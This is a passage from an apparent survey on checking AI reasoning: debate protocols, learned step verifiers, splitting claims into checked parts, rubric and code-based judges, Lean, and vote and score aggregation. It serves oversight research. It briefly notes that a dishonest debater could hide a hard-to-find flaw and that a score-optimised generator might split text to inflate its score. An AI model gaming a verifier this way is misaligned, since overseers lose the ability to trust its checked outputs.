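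*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) explains why this theorem does not directly solve the problem of checking AI systems. The theorem applies to tasks with exact mathematical definitions, and it fails when the computation can consult a black box, which gives answers without showing how it reached them. Human judgement is a black box in this sense. For example, whether a contract clause is clear depends on how people understand it, and nobody can write that judgement as a program.

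Their solution is to have two AI systems compete in front of the verifier. Suppose debater A claims that a computation of T steps gives a certain result, and debater B disputes it. The main version of the debate has three stages:

1. A writes out the whole transcript of the computation.
2. B points to one step that it says is wrong and identifies the earlier entries that the step depends on.
3. The verifier reads those entries and checks that one step, asking a person if the step requires judgement. If the step is right, A wins. Otherwise B wins.

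If A's claim is true, A can write a correct transcript, and any step B picks will pass. If the claim is false, the transcript must contain at least one wrong step, and B can win by finding it. In the card example, B might have to search up to 64 steps, but the verifier would read only two orders and one shuffle.

If a computation takes time T, an honest debater needs about T × log T, which is not much more. The verifier's time grows only with log T and the length of the questions it asks people, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however large T is. The method is called doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the verifier can work efficiently, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

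*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the verifier has to read when the computation is a circuit of two-input gates. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other points to one that is wrong. For a circuit with s gates, the verifier needs at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. With about a million gates, that is 23 bits: 20 to identify the gate, one for its claimed value and two for its inputs.

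Another version from the 2024 paper does not require A to write out the whole transcript. In the card example, A states the order after shuffle 32, and B chooses which half to dispute. A then states the order at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat this until one shuffle is left. After six rounds, the verifier has read six intermediate orders and needs to check only one shuffle.

People also disagree, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras extend the method to judgements that vary at random. In their example, an AI system reviews studies on caffeine and learning and has to exclude those with clear flaws. Debater A states that three quarters of people would find a study flawed. If B disputes this, the verifier asks a sample of people and compares the result with A's figure.

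The number of judgements this takes grows with K², where K measures how strongly the final result can react to small changes in individual judgements. It does not grow with the length of the computation. K is low for an average over many answers, which a single answer barely affects, and high for a result that depends on whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, since a single answer can change it. With the constants in the published method, even K = 1 requires more than eight million judgements to settle one disputed step. These constants come from a proof, and a practical system could presumably manage with far fewer judgements.

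Debate shifts most of the verifier's work to the debaters. Its guarantee assumes that an honest debater can accurately predict human judgements, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledge may overestimate AI systems. If debaters A and B are copies of one model with the same misconception, B may overlook A's wrong step, and the verifier will then never examine it. The method also needs a transcript that people could check in full if they had enough time, and a dishonest debater may write one whose flaw is very hard to find.

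### Learning to check steps

Outside formal mathematics and computer programs, there is usually no table of valid steps, so developers have to train a verifier on examples. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) calculate how many examples this takes. For each step, their verifier takes the problem and the trace up to that step and checks whether the step follows, assuming the earlier ones are right. It accepts the trace only if every step passes, and otherwise reports the first step that failed.

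The calculation assumes that training chooses from a finite set H of candidate verifiers and that one of them is perfect. The training examples are random traces, each labelled as correct or with the position of its first mistake. To find a verifier that errs on at most a share ε of new traces, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have this many examples:

(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here |H| is the number of candidates. A bad candidate is one that errs on more than a fraction ε of traces. The probability that it gets m random traces all right is at most (1 − ε)^m. With enough traces, it is unlikely that any bad candidate gets them all right. For a million candidates, about 1,840 traces are enough to be 99% confident that no candidate with an error rate above 1% gets them all right.

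This guarantee covers only new traces that come from the same source as the training examples. If the verifier rejects step 7 and the generator rewrites it until the trace passes, the final trace comes from a different source, so the 1% error rate no longer applies.

Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stricter goal. On most problems, the verifier must reject every faulty trace, whatever process produced it. If each problem has only a few correct traces and the learner is given them all, the number of problems needed for training follows the same formula. The learner can produce its own faulty examples by replacing each correct step with every other possible step, if the set of possible steps is finite.

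But most problems have many correct solutions, and the learner may see only one of them, chosen at random. The number of examples needed can then grow in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers instead of its logarithm. With a million candidates, this could mean millions of examples instead of a few thousand. Balcan and colleagues' method for this case accepts a trace only if every candidate that fits the examples accepts it. The perfect verifier is always one of those candidates, so the method never accepts a faulty trace, but it may reject many correct ones until it has seen enough examples.

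*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies a verifier that keeps learning from corrections while a generator responds to its verdicts. If the verifier is allowed both to accept wrong steps and to reject correct ones, the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate verifiers. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining candidates can discard at least half of them after each mistake, so a million candidates lead to at most about 20 mistakes. If the verifier must never accept a wrong step, each rejection of a correct step may rule out only one candidate, so a million candidates could lead to up to 999,999 such rejections. In some cases, allowing one more wrong acceptance prevents an arbitrarily large number of wrong rejections.

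The same paper shows how checking each step can improve a weak generator. A generator that gets each next step right half the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about once in a million attempts. With a perfect step verifier, it can retry each step until it passes, which takes about 40 single-step tries on average for all 20 steps.

Both papers assume that a verifier can judge each step from the problem and the earlier steps. Their bounds limit the number of examples or mistakes, not the amount of computation, so checking a single step could still require more computation than a model can do in one call.

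### What the trace has to contain

Each step must be small enough for one check. If the trace gives the order of the cards after every eighth shuffle, each check has to follow eight shuffles, which may still be manageable. If it gives the order only after shuffles 32 and 64, each step is a bare claim about 32 shuffles. He et al. make the same point about process reward models, which score each step of a trace. A model that scores the trace in a single pass cannot check a step that hides a long serial calculation.

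Checking whether a step follows from its premises can be much easier than checking whether it leads towards a solution. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves this with a puzzle in which the solver sets true-or-false variables to satisfy the condition "x is true, or formula F holds". A complete solution is quick to check. But if the first step sets x to false, deciding whether a solution is still possible means deciding whether F can be satisfied, and nobody knows a fast general method for that. A trace can therefore consist entirely of valid steps and still not reach the claim, so the verifier also has to confirm that the last line is the claim.

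Every step must include the premises it uses. To check shuffle 40, the verifier needs the order after shuffle 39 and a description of shuffle 40. If either is missing, the verifier has to reconstruct it or guess. In a prose argument, the missing premise may be a definition from several pages earlier or a fact that the writer took for granted.

Finally, the trace must include every step. If the generator skips shuffle 40 and applies shuffle 41 to the order after shuffle 39, each line still follows from the previous one by a shuffle in the original list, but the final order is wrong. The verifier catches this only if it compares each step with the shuffle at the same position in that list. Omissions are harder to detect when there is no such list. GPT-4o left out one case in the earlier problem about primes, and checking each written case separately would not have revealed the mistake. The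 verifier also needs to check that the cases cover every possibility.

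## How a claim is split and its parts are checked

To check a claim in parts, a system extracts the sub-claims, records how they depend on each other, gathers the premises for each check, runs the checks, and combines the results into one verdict with a reason. Existing systems roughly follow this outline but differ in how large they make the parts, how much text each checker is given, and whether the checker is a language model or an ordinary program.

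### The stages and their costs

In pseudocode, the whole procedure is short:

```
function CHECK(problem, trace, claim):
    parts = SPLIT(problem, trace)
    for each part in parts:
        part.premises = FIND_PREMISES(part, problem, earlier parts)
    for each part in parts:            # these checks can run in parallel
        checker = CHOOSE_CHECKER(part)
        part.verdict, part.reason = checker(part.text, part.premises)
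    if the last part does not state the claim:
        return reject, "the trace does not reach the claim"
    return COMBINE(all verdicts), all reasons
```

FIND_PREMISES may choose only from the problem and from earlier parts. Without this rule, two parts could cite each other and both pass with no other support. With the rule, the parts form a directed acyclic graph, meaning that no chain of citations leads back to the part where it started. The simplest version of COMBINE accepts the claim only if every part passes.

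| Stage | Input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Problem and trace | Numbered sub-claims | One call that rewrites the trace, or nothing if the generator numbered its steps |
| Record dependencies | Sub-claims | The premises of each one | Often part of the same call |
| Gather premises | Sub-claims and dependencies | One prompt per check | No call, but it sets the length of every prompt |
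| Check | One sub-claim and its premises | A verdict and a reason | One call or program run per sub-claim |
| Combine | All verdicts and reasons | One verdict and the place of any failure | Almost nothing |

The number of tokens read depends heavily on how much context each check gets. Suppose a trace has 20 paragraphs of 200 tokens each. A verifier that reads it once takes in 4,000 tokens. If each check includes one paragraph and two others that serve as premises, the 20 checks together take in at most 12,000 tokens. If each check includes the paragraph and everything before it, the total is 42,000. Each check also involves writing out reasoning, which usually costs more per token than reading.

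### A six-step argument with one mistake

A workshop's heater draws 2 kilowatts and runs 6 hours a day, 250 working days a year. Electricity costs €0.30 per kilowatt-hour (kWh). A new heater costs €1,200 and would use 40% less electricity. A model generates the claim that the new heater would pay for itself within three years, with six steps to support it.

| Step | Sub-claim | Premises the checker sees | Verdict |
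|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The old heater uses 12 kWh a day. | 2 kilowatts, 6 hours a day | Accept |
| 2 | It uses 3,000 kWh a year. | Step 1; 250 working days | Accept |
| 3 | It costs €900 a year to run. | Step 2; €0.30 per kWh | Accept |
| 4 | The new heater would cost €360 a year to run. | Step 3; 40% less electricity | Reject: 40% less than €900 is €540 |
| 5 | The new heater would save €540 a year. | Steps 3 and 4 | Accept |
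| 6 | It would pay for itself in about 2.2 years, which is within three. | Step 5; price of €1,200 | Accept |

As in the card example, the steps after the mistake pass because they follow from their premises. But the claim is false, because the new heater would actually save €360 a year and take about 3.3 years to pay for itself. The system rejects the claim and returns the reason step 4 failed. The generator can keep steps 1 to 3 but has to redo steps 5 and 6, which depend on the wrong figure.

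The example also shows why the choice of checker matters. A calculator program could check most of these steps. But if it only redid the arithmetic in step 4, it would find that 40% of 900 is 360 and accept the step. The mistake is in what the 360 stands for, so the checker has to understand the words "40% less".

### Checking in parts compared with checking the whole

Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) describe an early version of this pipeline in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. GPT-3.5-turbo writes its solutions in a format called Natural Program. The model first lists and numbers the facts in the question, then begins each step with a new number and the numbers of the premises that step uses. A separate call to the same model receives only one step and its listed premises.

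Ling and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of problems, with 50 valid and 50 flawed solutions for each. When the model judged ordinary solutions as a whole, it accepted 97% of the valid ones and 93% of the flawed ones, a likelihood ratio barely above 1. When it judged Natural Program solutions step by step, it accepted 85% of the valid ones and 46% of the flawed ones, a ratio of 1.8. On grade-school maths the ratio was about 5. Some of this improvement may come from the Natural Program format, because the solutions judged step by step were also written differently.

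The method made no difference on a task that asks for the last letters of several words joined together, where accuracy was 51% with or without it. Ling and colleagues suspect this is because each step depends on all the earlier ones. Filtering out solutions that failed the check also slightly lowered the accuracy of the final answers, partly because it removed solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

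Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Graph of Verification* that newer models also benefit from checking in parts. Their simplest test used triangles of numbers in which each new row contains the sums of neighbouring numbers in the row before. Half of the triangles had one wrong digit in one sum. The verifier either checked the whole triangle at once or checked one addition per call. For school and olympiad maths problems written in prose, it checked one paragraph per call, with all the earlier paragraphs available.

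The main measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of correct solutions the verifier accepts and the share of faulty solutions in which it finds the first wrong step. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower share, so a verifier that accepts every solution, and therefore finds no wrong steps, scores zero.

| Task | Verifier | F1, whole solution | F1, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles with 8 starting numbers | Qwen2.5-72B | 49.5 | 98.1 |
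| Grade-school maths | Qwen2.5-32B | 59.8 | 78.1 |
| Harder school maths | Qwen2.5-32B | 49.4 | 72.7 |
| Olympiad maths | Qwen2.5-32B | 35.9 | 65.2 |
| Grade-school maths | Llama3.3-70B | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| Olympiad maths | Llama3.3-70B | 46.0 | 60.5 |

On the olympiad problems, Qwen2.5-32B found the first error in 55% of faulty solutions when it checked paragraphs separately, up from 22%. It also accepted 80% of correct solutions, down from 90%. If we count every faulty solution in which it missed the first error as accepted, the likelihood ratio rose from about 1.2 to 1.8. The true ratios could be higher, since the verifier may have rejected some of those solutions for the wrong reason.

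Part of the gain on the triangles comes from the change of prompt rather than from splitting. A triangle with two starting numbers contains only one addition, so it can't be split. On these triangles, the F1 of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, still rose from 82.3 with the whole-solution prompt to 97.1 with the prompt for single additions. The second prompt is shorter and its question is simpler.

The separate checks also used much more computation. Fang and colleagues report that, with Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-solution check generated about 150 tokens per triangle and the separate checks about 2,800. On grade-school maths, the counts were about 105 and 520. The separate checks cost 9.5 times as much in total for the triangles and 3.6 times as much for the maths problems. These results show that separate checks catch more errors, but not that they beat a single call that writes equally long reasoning.

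A lack of serial depth is also unlikely to explain the failures on triangles, since both numbers in every addition are already written down. The verifier was instructed to examine each equation and appeared to do so in its reasoning, but it still missed errors. One practical benefit of separate calls is that the system, rather than the model, ensures that every step gets its own check.

### How large the parts should be

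Small parts are easier to check and show exactly where a mistake is, but they require more calls. In ordinary prose it is also often unclear where one step ends, because a sentence may contain two inferences or only part of one. Fang and colleagues argue that splitting such text into the smallest possible steps is fragile, so they use single additions as steps for the triangles and whole paragraphs for the maths solutions.

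They did not compare the two sizes on the same task, so their results don't show which is better for prose. The best size probably also depends on the verifier. A part must not contain more dependent steps than the verifier can follow, but splitting a step that it already handles well uses more compute and adds another verdict that could be wrong. A developer could compare several part sizes by checking the same solutions at each size with the same total number of tokens.

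### How much context each check should see

A checker can be given everything that came before a step or only the premises needed to check it. Ling and colleagues compared the two using the same step-by-step method. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy averaged 57% with all the earlier material and 69% with only the necessary premises. The largest gain was on grade-school maths, where accuracy rose from 60% to 84%. On questions about dates, the share of valid solutions the model accepted rose from 26% to 90%. Ling and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing irrelevant text that distracted the model.

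The prompt mattered just as much, and short context alone was not enough for this model. When Ling and colleagues still showed only the necessary premises but removed the single worked example from the prompt, accuracy fell from 69% to 53%.

Fang and colleagues got better results with longer context. They compared their method with PARC, which uses a language model to find the minimal premises of each step in a finished solution. With Qwen2.5-32B as the verifier, checking each paragraph with all earlier text gave an F1 of 78.1 on grade-school maths and 72.7 on harder school maths, compared with 70.0 and 66.5 for PARC. The PARC figures come from its developers' published replies to reviewers, and the two methods differ in other ways, so context may not explain the whole difference.

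These findings are compatible if minimal context helps only when the list of premises is correct. In Natural Program, the generator names its premises as it writes. PARC has to infer them afterwards, and a missing premise can make a valid step look wrong. The newer models may also be less affected by extra context. Showing only the premises takes little compute and seems to work well when the dependencies are explicit, as in a calculation, but including more context is safer when they are uncertain.

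### Who does the splitting

If the generator does the splitting, it can number its steps as it writes them. This takes little extra work, and no one has to guess what the generator meant. But the generator can still name the wrong premises. In an example from Ling and colleagues, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less in April. GPT-3.5-turbo correctly calculated 0.46 inches for April, but it listed only the difference as a premise, not the March figure, so the checker rejected the step.

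A separate model can split text that was not written in steps, including text written by a person, but it may misread the argument, and running it takes extra compute. Fang and colleagues avoid both problems by using the text's existing paragraph breaks, which works only if each paragraph is a sensible unit. A generator optimised for high scores may also split the text badly because doing so raises its score, so designers who let the generator choose the parts should not assume that the choice is neutral.

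### Choosing a checker

Checking a factual sub-claim often depends more on finding a source than on reasoning. FActScore (2023) splits a long text into single facts and checks each against a reference source. SAFE (2024) also splits the text into facts, but checks them using web searches. Both treat the facts as separate items, which suits a biography better than an argument whose later steps depend on earlier ones.

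Evaluators increasingly use rubrics, lists of specific requirements an output should meet, to judge research reports and programming work by language models. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models check these requirements one at a time. Its test, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each pairing an output with one requirement and a human label for whether the output meets it. The outputs are research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and logs of programming agents averaging 49,400 tokens.

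The best of 18 models reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on the reports and 89.4% on the logs. Human annotators, measured against the final agreed labels, averaged 94.5% and 90.5%. So a strong model can check a single, clearly worded requirement about as well as a person. Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous requirements and ones that combined several conditions, so accuracy would probably be lower on carelessly split sub-claims.

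The models' two common mistakes were accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement and adding conditions that the requirement did not contain. In one log, the rules required an agent to read a file before editing it, but the agent created a file and edited it without reading it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview accepted this because it treated the new file as already known. Strictness also varied with the task, with GPT-5.4 stricter on programming logs than on research reports.

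If a sub-claim is about the state of a computer, a program can often check it directly. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,000 tasks in which an agent operates desktop software, such as spreadsheets and browsers. Each task has about seven success criteria, which a program checks by reading files, databases or the application's internal state.

Human annotators judged whether the agent had succeeded on each of 120 tasks. The coded checks agreed with them on 113 tasks, while a language model that judged the same criteria agreed on 95. On individual criteria, the coded checks agreed with the annotators 97.3% of the time and the language model 92.2%.

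Much of this difference probably comes from the information each checker had. The model judge read the agent's reasoning and actions and looked at selected screenshots. A screenshot may not show whether the agent typed two values into one spreadsheet cell or two neighbouring cells, but the spreadsheet file does. A model that could inspect the file might do better than the judge in this experiment.

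Coded checks also contain mistakes, especially since a model wrote them. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 practice tasks and compared the coded verdicts with those of a language model. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the coded check was wrong on 76 of these. An automatic procedure repaired 68 of the 76. On the 120 tasks with human verdicts, the repairs raised the coded checks' agreement with those verdicts from about 85% to 94%. Before the repairs, the coded checks had agreed with the human verdicts on only about seven more tasks than the model judge had.

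Code was unsuitable for checking some criteria. For example, a program may find an arrow and two boxes in a diagram but be unable to tell whether the arrow visibly connects them. Wei and colleagues left 17 tasks with such criteria out of the benchmark. The result of 113 out of 120 therefore applies to tasks selected because a program can check them, and is weak evidence about work in general.

### One item per call or several

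Checking one item per call can use many tokens when every call must include the same long text. For an average programming log in RuVerBench, checking ten requirements one per call takes about 494,000 input tokens. Checking five per call reduces this to about 99,000.

Peng and colleagues tested checking several requirements in one call, using six models on a fifth of their items. For research reports, putting two to four requirements in a call changed the score by −6.5 to +2.3 points. For programming logs, every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five requirements. Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with two requirements per call and 31 with four. GLM-5.1 lost 5 points with two and 35 with five.

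The exact sizes of these losses are uncertain. If the smaller set had the same proportions as the full one, it contained only about 29 unmet requirements from programming logs, spread over four categories. One more mistake on an unmet requirement could then change a model's score by nearly two points. This may explain why one model lost 9.5 points with two requirements per call, gained 6.6 with three, and lost 15.4 with four. But the losses with four or five are too large and too consistent to be due to chance alone.

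Peng and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of output to how the evidence is spread out. A requirement about an agent's use of tools may depend on dozens of actions, failures and corrections across the log, and a verifier checking several requirements in one call has to find the evidence for all of them. The experiment used requirements that did not depend on one another, so it doesn't show what happens when one call checks several consecutive steps of an argument. For long logs, though, single-item calls are clearly safer if the user has the budget for them.

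### Chains of up to 54 checked facts

A system can also check each sub-claim before anything else builds on it. *Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for research mathematics. Several worker agents search for proofs in parallel while a main agent plans the work. When a worker has a candidate proof of a potentially useful statement, it submits both, along with a list of the earlier facts that the proof uses.

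A new copy of the verifier then judges the submission. It can look up the cited facts, but it has no memory of earlier submissions and does not see how the worker found the proof. If it accepts the proof, the statement joins a shared collection of facts that all workers can use. If it rejects the proof, the worker receives the verifier's objections and can revise.

The largest of the six projects was about matroids, structures that generalise linear independence. Seven workers ran for about five days and produced 3,157 accepted facts, in chains of dependent facts up to 54 long. The final theorem relied on 664 of these facts. An earlier system called Rethlas, with the same models as worker and verifier, failed to produce an accepted proof in three attempts.

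Rethlas keeps the whole argument in one document, so the comparison is some evidence for storing and checking facts separately. But Danus also had parallel workers and a main agent that consulted a stronger model. Given these differences and only one problem, the comparison can't show how much of the success was due to splitting.

Liu and colleagues report only "a handful" of verifier errors across all their experiments and do not give a measured error rate. Most of the errors came from inaccurate statements in published papers, because the verifier treats cited results as correct. In one project, a paper contained a wrong definition of "nilpotent", and the mistake spread into the proof. Human experts noticed the mistake when they read the manuscript. Because Danus had recorded the dependencies, it could remove the 23 affected facts and rebuild the argument from the rest. In the matroid project,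 experts found a lemma that was true but had an incomplete proof.

This record is encouraging, but it is based mostly on what experts found in the finished papers. Liu and colleagues do not report a human check of the matroid project's accepted facts that were not part of the final proof, of which there were about 2,500. The workers and the verifier also run on the same model, GPT-5.5. Hiding a worker's search may keep the verifier from being persuaded by the worker's reasoning, but it cannot remove misconceptions they share.

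Errors also appeared when Danus turned correct facts into a readable paper. Summarising several facts in one sentence can create a new, unchecked claim. In one draft, an important lemma was wrong even though the facts behind it were right. Danus therefore also runs the finished manuscript through the verifier. The verifier rejected that draft, and Danus corrected it.

The main agent also once declared a problem solved when it was not. The matroid problem asked for a result about an object defined with integers, but Danus had proved a weaker version with rational numbers. Danus proved the integer version after human experts pointed this out. Here a capable model made a mistake in comparing the last part with the original claim, a step that looks trivial in the pseudocode.

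### Proof assistants

Proof assistants also split a proof into steps so small that a simple program can check each one. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. Lean translates the proof into a fully detailed form, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows the rules of Lean's logic.

Lean treats each statement as a type and each proof as an expression of that type. Suppose f is a theorem that turns any proof that a number is even into a proof that its square is even, and h is a proof that n is even. Then applying f to h gives a proof that n² is even. Lean's kernel checks that f accepts h and that the result has the type of the claim, much as a compiler checks that a function receives and returns the right kinds of data.

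Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whether a mathematician, a search program or an unreliable language model wrote it. Unless the kernel has a fault or the axioms contradict each other, it accepts a formal statement only if the proof is valid. Lean lets authors mark a gap with a placeholder or add axioms, so users also need to check that the finished proof depends on no placeholders or unwanted axioms.

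But the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the original claim. In the heater example, someone would have to translate "uses 40% less electricity" into a formula. If they defined the new cost as 900 × (1 − 0.4), Lean would not accept a proof that it equals 360. But if they defined it as 900 × 0.4, Lean would accept the proof, because the mistake would be in the definition.

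Formal proofs also take a lot of work to write. Authors have to supply details that mathematicians normally leave out, and sometimes first define whole areas of mathematics that Lean's libraries don't cover. A rejected proof may therefore be wrong or merely incomplete. Many other claims, such as that a contract clause is clear, have no useful formal version.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI said that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. For a formalised result, readers mainly need to check that the definitions and theorem statement match the intended claim. For the others, someone has to check the whole argument. Liu and colleagues report that experts typically needed a week or two to check results that Danus had produced in a day or two. Even at one week each, a hundred informal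 manuscripts would take one expert about two years.

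## How the separate verdicts are combined

Under the simplest rule, the verifier accepts a claim only if every part passes. Let t be the chance that it accepts a true part, and f the chance that it accepts a false one. If its errors on different parts are independent, the probability that it accepts a claim with n parts is tⁿ if every part is true, and tⁿ⁻¹ × f if exactly one part is false.

Suppose a claim has 20 parts, and the verifier accepts 98% of true parts and 10% of false ones. It then accepts a correct claim with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67%, and a claim with one false part with probability 0.98¹⁹ × 0.10, or 6.8%. Wrongly rejecting 2% of true parts therefore makes it reject a third of correct claims, and with 35 parts it would reject more than half. To accept 95% of correct 20-part claims, it would have to accept 99.74% of true parts.

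If one of the n parts is false, the likelihood ratio for the whole claim is tⁿ / (tⁿ⁻¹ × f) = t/f. Here that is 9.8 for any n, the same as for a single part. Splitting therefore helps under this rule only if the verifier distinguishes true parts from false ones better than it distinguishes correct whole claims from wrong ones. Each additional false part multiplies the ratio by another 9.8, but one false part is the case to plan for because the steps after a mistake usually pass.

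If errors on different parts are not independent, the figures change within limits. A claim with one false part passes at most 10% of the time, because that part has to pass. A correct claim, whose twenty parts each have a 2% chance of being wrongly rejected, passes between 60% of the time (if those errors never coincide) and 98% (if they always do).

### Several votes on each part

Asking the verifier three times about each part and taking the majority reduces both kinds of error, provided the three votes are independent. The verifier then accepts a true part with probability 0.98³ + 3 × 0.98² × 0.02, or 99.88%, and a false part with probability 2.8%. It accepts the whole claim with probability about 98% if the claim is true and 2.7% if it is false.

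The table compares this method with two other ways to use repeated votes. The system makes another call only while a vote is undecided, but it checks every part even after one has failed.

| Voting rule | Correct claim accepted | Claim with one false part accepted | Likelihood ratio | Average calls for a correct claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per part | 67% | 6.8% | 9.8 | 20 |
| Majority of three votes on each part | 98% | 2.7% | 36 | 41 |
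| Votes on each part until one verdict leads by two | 99% | 1.2% | 82 | 42 |
| Majority of three verdicts on the whole, each from one vote per part | 74% | 1.3% | 56 | 49 |

Voting on each part works much better for correct claims than voting on the final verdict, because it corrects a stray rejection of one part before that rejection causes the whole claim to be rejected. Voting until one verdict leads by two takes only one more call than a majority of three, because the two rules differ only when the first two votes disagree.

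In the earlier example of a trace with 20 paragraphs, each check involved reading 600 tokens, so 42 calls would involve about 25,000. A verifier could read the whole trace six times with the same number of tokens. A fair test of splitting would therefore compare it with several votes on the whole trace rather than a single vote.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting at each step of the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The votes were used to generate the next step, not to verify a finished one. Each call to GPT-4.1-mini received the solution method, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call until one reply had three more votes than any other.

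If each reply is right with probability p and all wrong replies are identical, which is the worst case, the right reply wins a race to a lead of k with this probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With p = 99%, a lead of two gives a 90% chance of a perfect run over 1,000 steps, and a lead of four gives a 99% chance over a million steps. The real run made no errors, but with three or more replies per step, it took over three million calls.

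Here too, the main worry was whether errors were independent. Meyerson and colleagues discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Replies over about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long replies were too rare to change the average error rate much, but without the filter, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would produce. Discarding suspect replies reduced that number, though one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

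The same formula applies to accept-or-reject verdicts with independent errors, and the third row of the table uses it. However, verifiers' errors may not be independent enough for the formula to hold. In the Hanoi task, each step had one right answer and the prompt contained the method for finding it, so most errors were slips. But a verifier that misunderstands a step may misunderstand it every time.

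### When the votes agree

If the three votes on a part are always the same, the majority always matches the first vote. The system still accepts 67% of correct claims and 6.8% of claims with one false part, but it makes at least twice as many calls.

Votes can also be independent for one kind of error and not the other. Suppose the verifier rejects true parts at random, but always accepts the same 10% of false parts and always rejects the rest. Taking the majority of three votes on each part then raises the acceptance rate for correct claims to 98%. It also raises the rate for claims with one false part from 6.8% to 9.8%, because single votes had stopped some of these claims only by wrongly rejecting a true part. The likelihood ratio barely changes, from 9.8 to 10.

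Iyengar gives the exact condition under which extra votes do harm. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that one call accepts, and Tₖ and Fₖ the shares that a majority of k calls accepts. More calls lower the attainable precision, meaning the precision a system approaches as it draws more and more candidates, exactly when:

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

In the experiment, each call went to one of eight judges picked at random. Making nine calls instead of one lowered the attainable precision on 61% of tasks in MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, but raised it on 86% of tasks in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

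The difference comes from how many of the eight judges accept each wrong answer, because a majority vote amplifies the more common verdict. A wrong answer that six judges accept passes a single call to a random judge 75% of the time, but it passes a majority vote of nine such calls 95% of the time. If only two judges accept it, those rates fall to 25% and about 5%. Many of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by most judges, as described earlier, so voting let more of them through. On GPQA, voting let through fewer wrong answers and more correct ones.

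Voting can still improve precision when it accepts more wrong answers, though. In one of Iyengar's constructed examples, 60% of wrong answers pass 75% of calls and the rest pass 5%, so voting over unlimited calls raises wrong acceptances from 47% to 60%. When 40% of candidates are correct and each correct answer passes 60% of calls, voting raises correct acceptances from 60% to 100% and precision from 46% to 53%. If instead 90% of those correct answers always pass and the rest never do, voting leaves correct acceptances at 90%, and precision falls from 56% to 50%.

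The harm on MATH-500 was small. Average attainable precision stayed at about 72%, and the share of problems solved changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, average attainable precision rose from 57% to 64%, and using nine calls raised the share of questions solved by 4.8 points when each question had 64 candidates.

Nine votes were useful on GPQA, but generating more answers was often a better use of the same compute. When each judge call used as much compute as generating an answer and total compute was fixed, always making nine judge calls scored 3.8 points below the best split between generating and judging, and always making one scored 2.6 points below it.

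### Averages, products and the weakest part

Many verifiers return numerical scores, which a system can combine in several ways. For example, suppose two claims have 20 parts each. Claim A is correct, but the verifier gives every part only 0.93. Claim B has 19 true parts that score 0.99 and one false part that scores 0.05.

| Rule | Claim A (correct) | Claim B (one false part) |
|---|---|---|
| Every part must score at least 0.5 | Accept | Reject |
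| Score of the weakest part | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Product of the scores | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.930 | 0.943 |
| Average weighted by dependence | 0.930 | 0.900 to 0.986 |

The average ranks the wrong claim above the correct one. Even if the verifier is certain that a part is false, that part can lower the average by at most 0.05 when there are 20 parts, and by at most 0.01 when there are 100. An average suits an essay whose strengths can make up for its weaknesses, but not a chain of reasoning, where sound steps can't make up for a false one.

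Weighting the parts by dependence doesn't solve the problem, because a fatal mistake late in the argument barely lowers the score. In the table, each part's weight is one plus the number of later parts that build on it, and the parts form a single chain. Claim B then scores 0.900 if the first step is false but 0.986 if the last one is, even though either mistake is fatal. Dependence is more useful for deciding which parts to count. If three of the 20 parts are side remarks that the conclusion doesn't use, the system can leave them out, and the chance of accepting a correct claim under the all-must-pass rule rises from 67% to 71%.

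Requiring every part to pass is wrong when the claim does not depend on every part. If two separate ten-step arguments each establish the claim, one sound argument is enough. Accepting the claim when either argument passes gives a true positive rate of 97%. If each argument for a false claim contains one false step, the false positive rate is 16%, because wrongly passing either argument is enough to accept the claim.

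Multiplying the scores gives the probability that the whole claim is right, provided each score is the true probability that its part is right given that the earlier parts are. Real scores are seldom that accurate, and small errors compound. If every part scores 0.98, the product is 0.67 for 20 parts and 0.02 for 200, so a threshold that works for short traces rejects nearly all long ones. Using the lowest score instead avoids this compounding, but a claim with one doubtful part then gets the same score as a claim with ten equally doubtful parts. The lowest score is also only an upper limit on the probability that the whole claim is right, since a claim can't be more likely to be right than any part it depends on.

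### One judge under different rules

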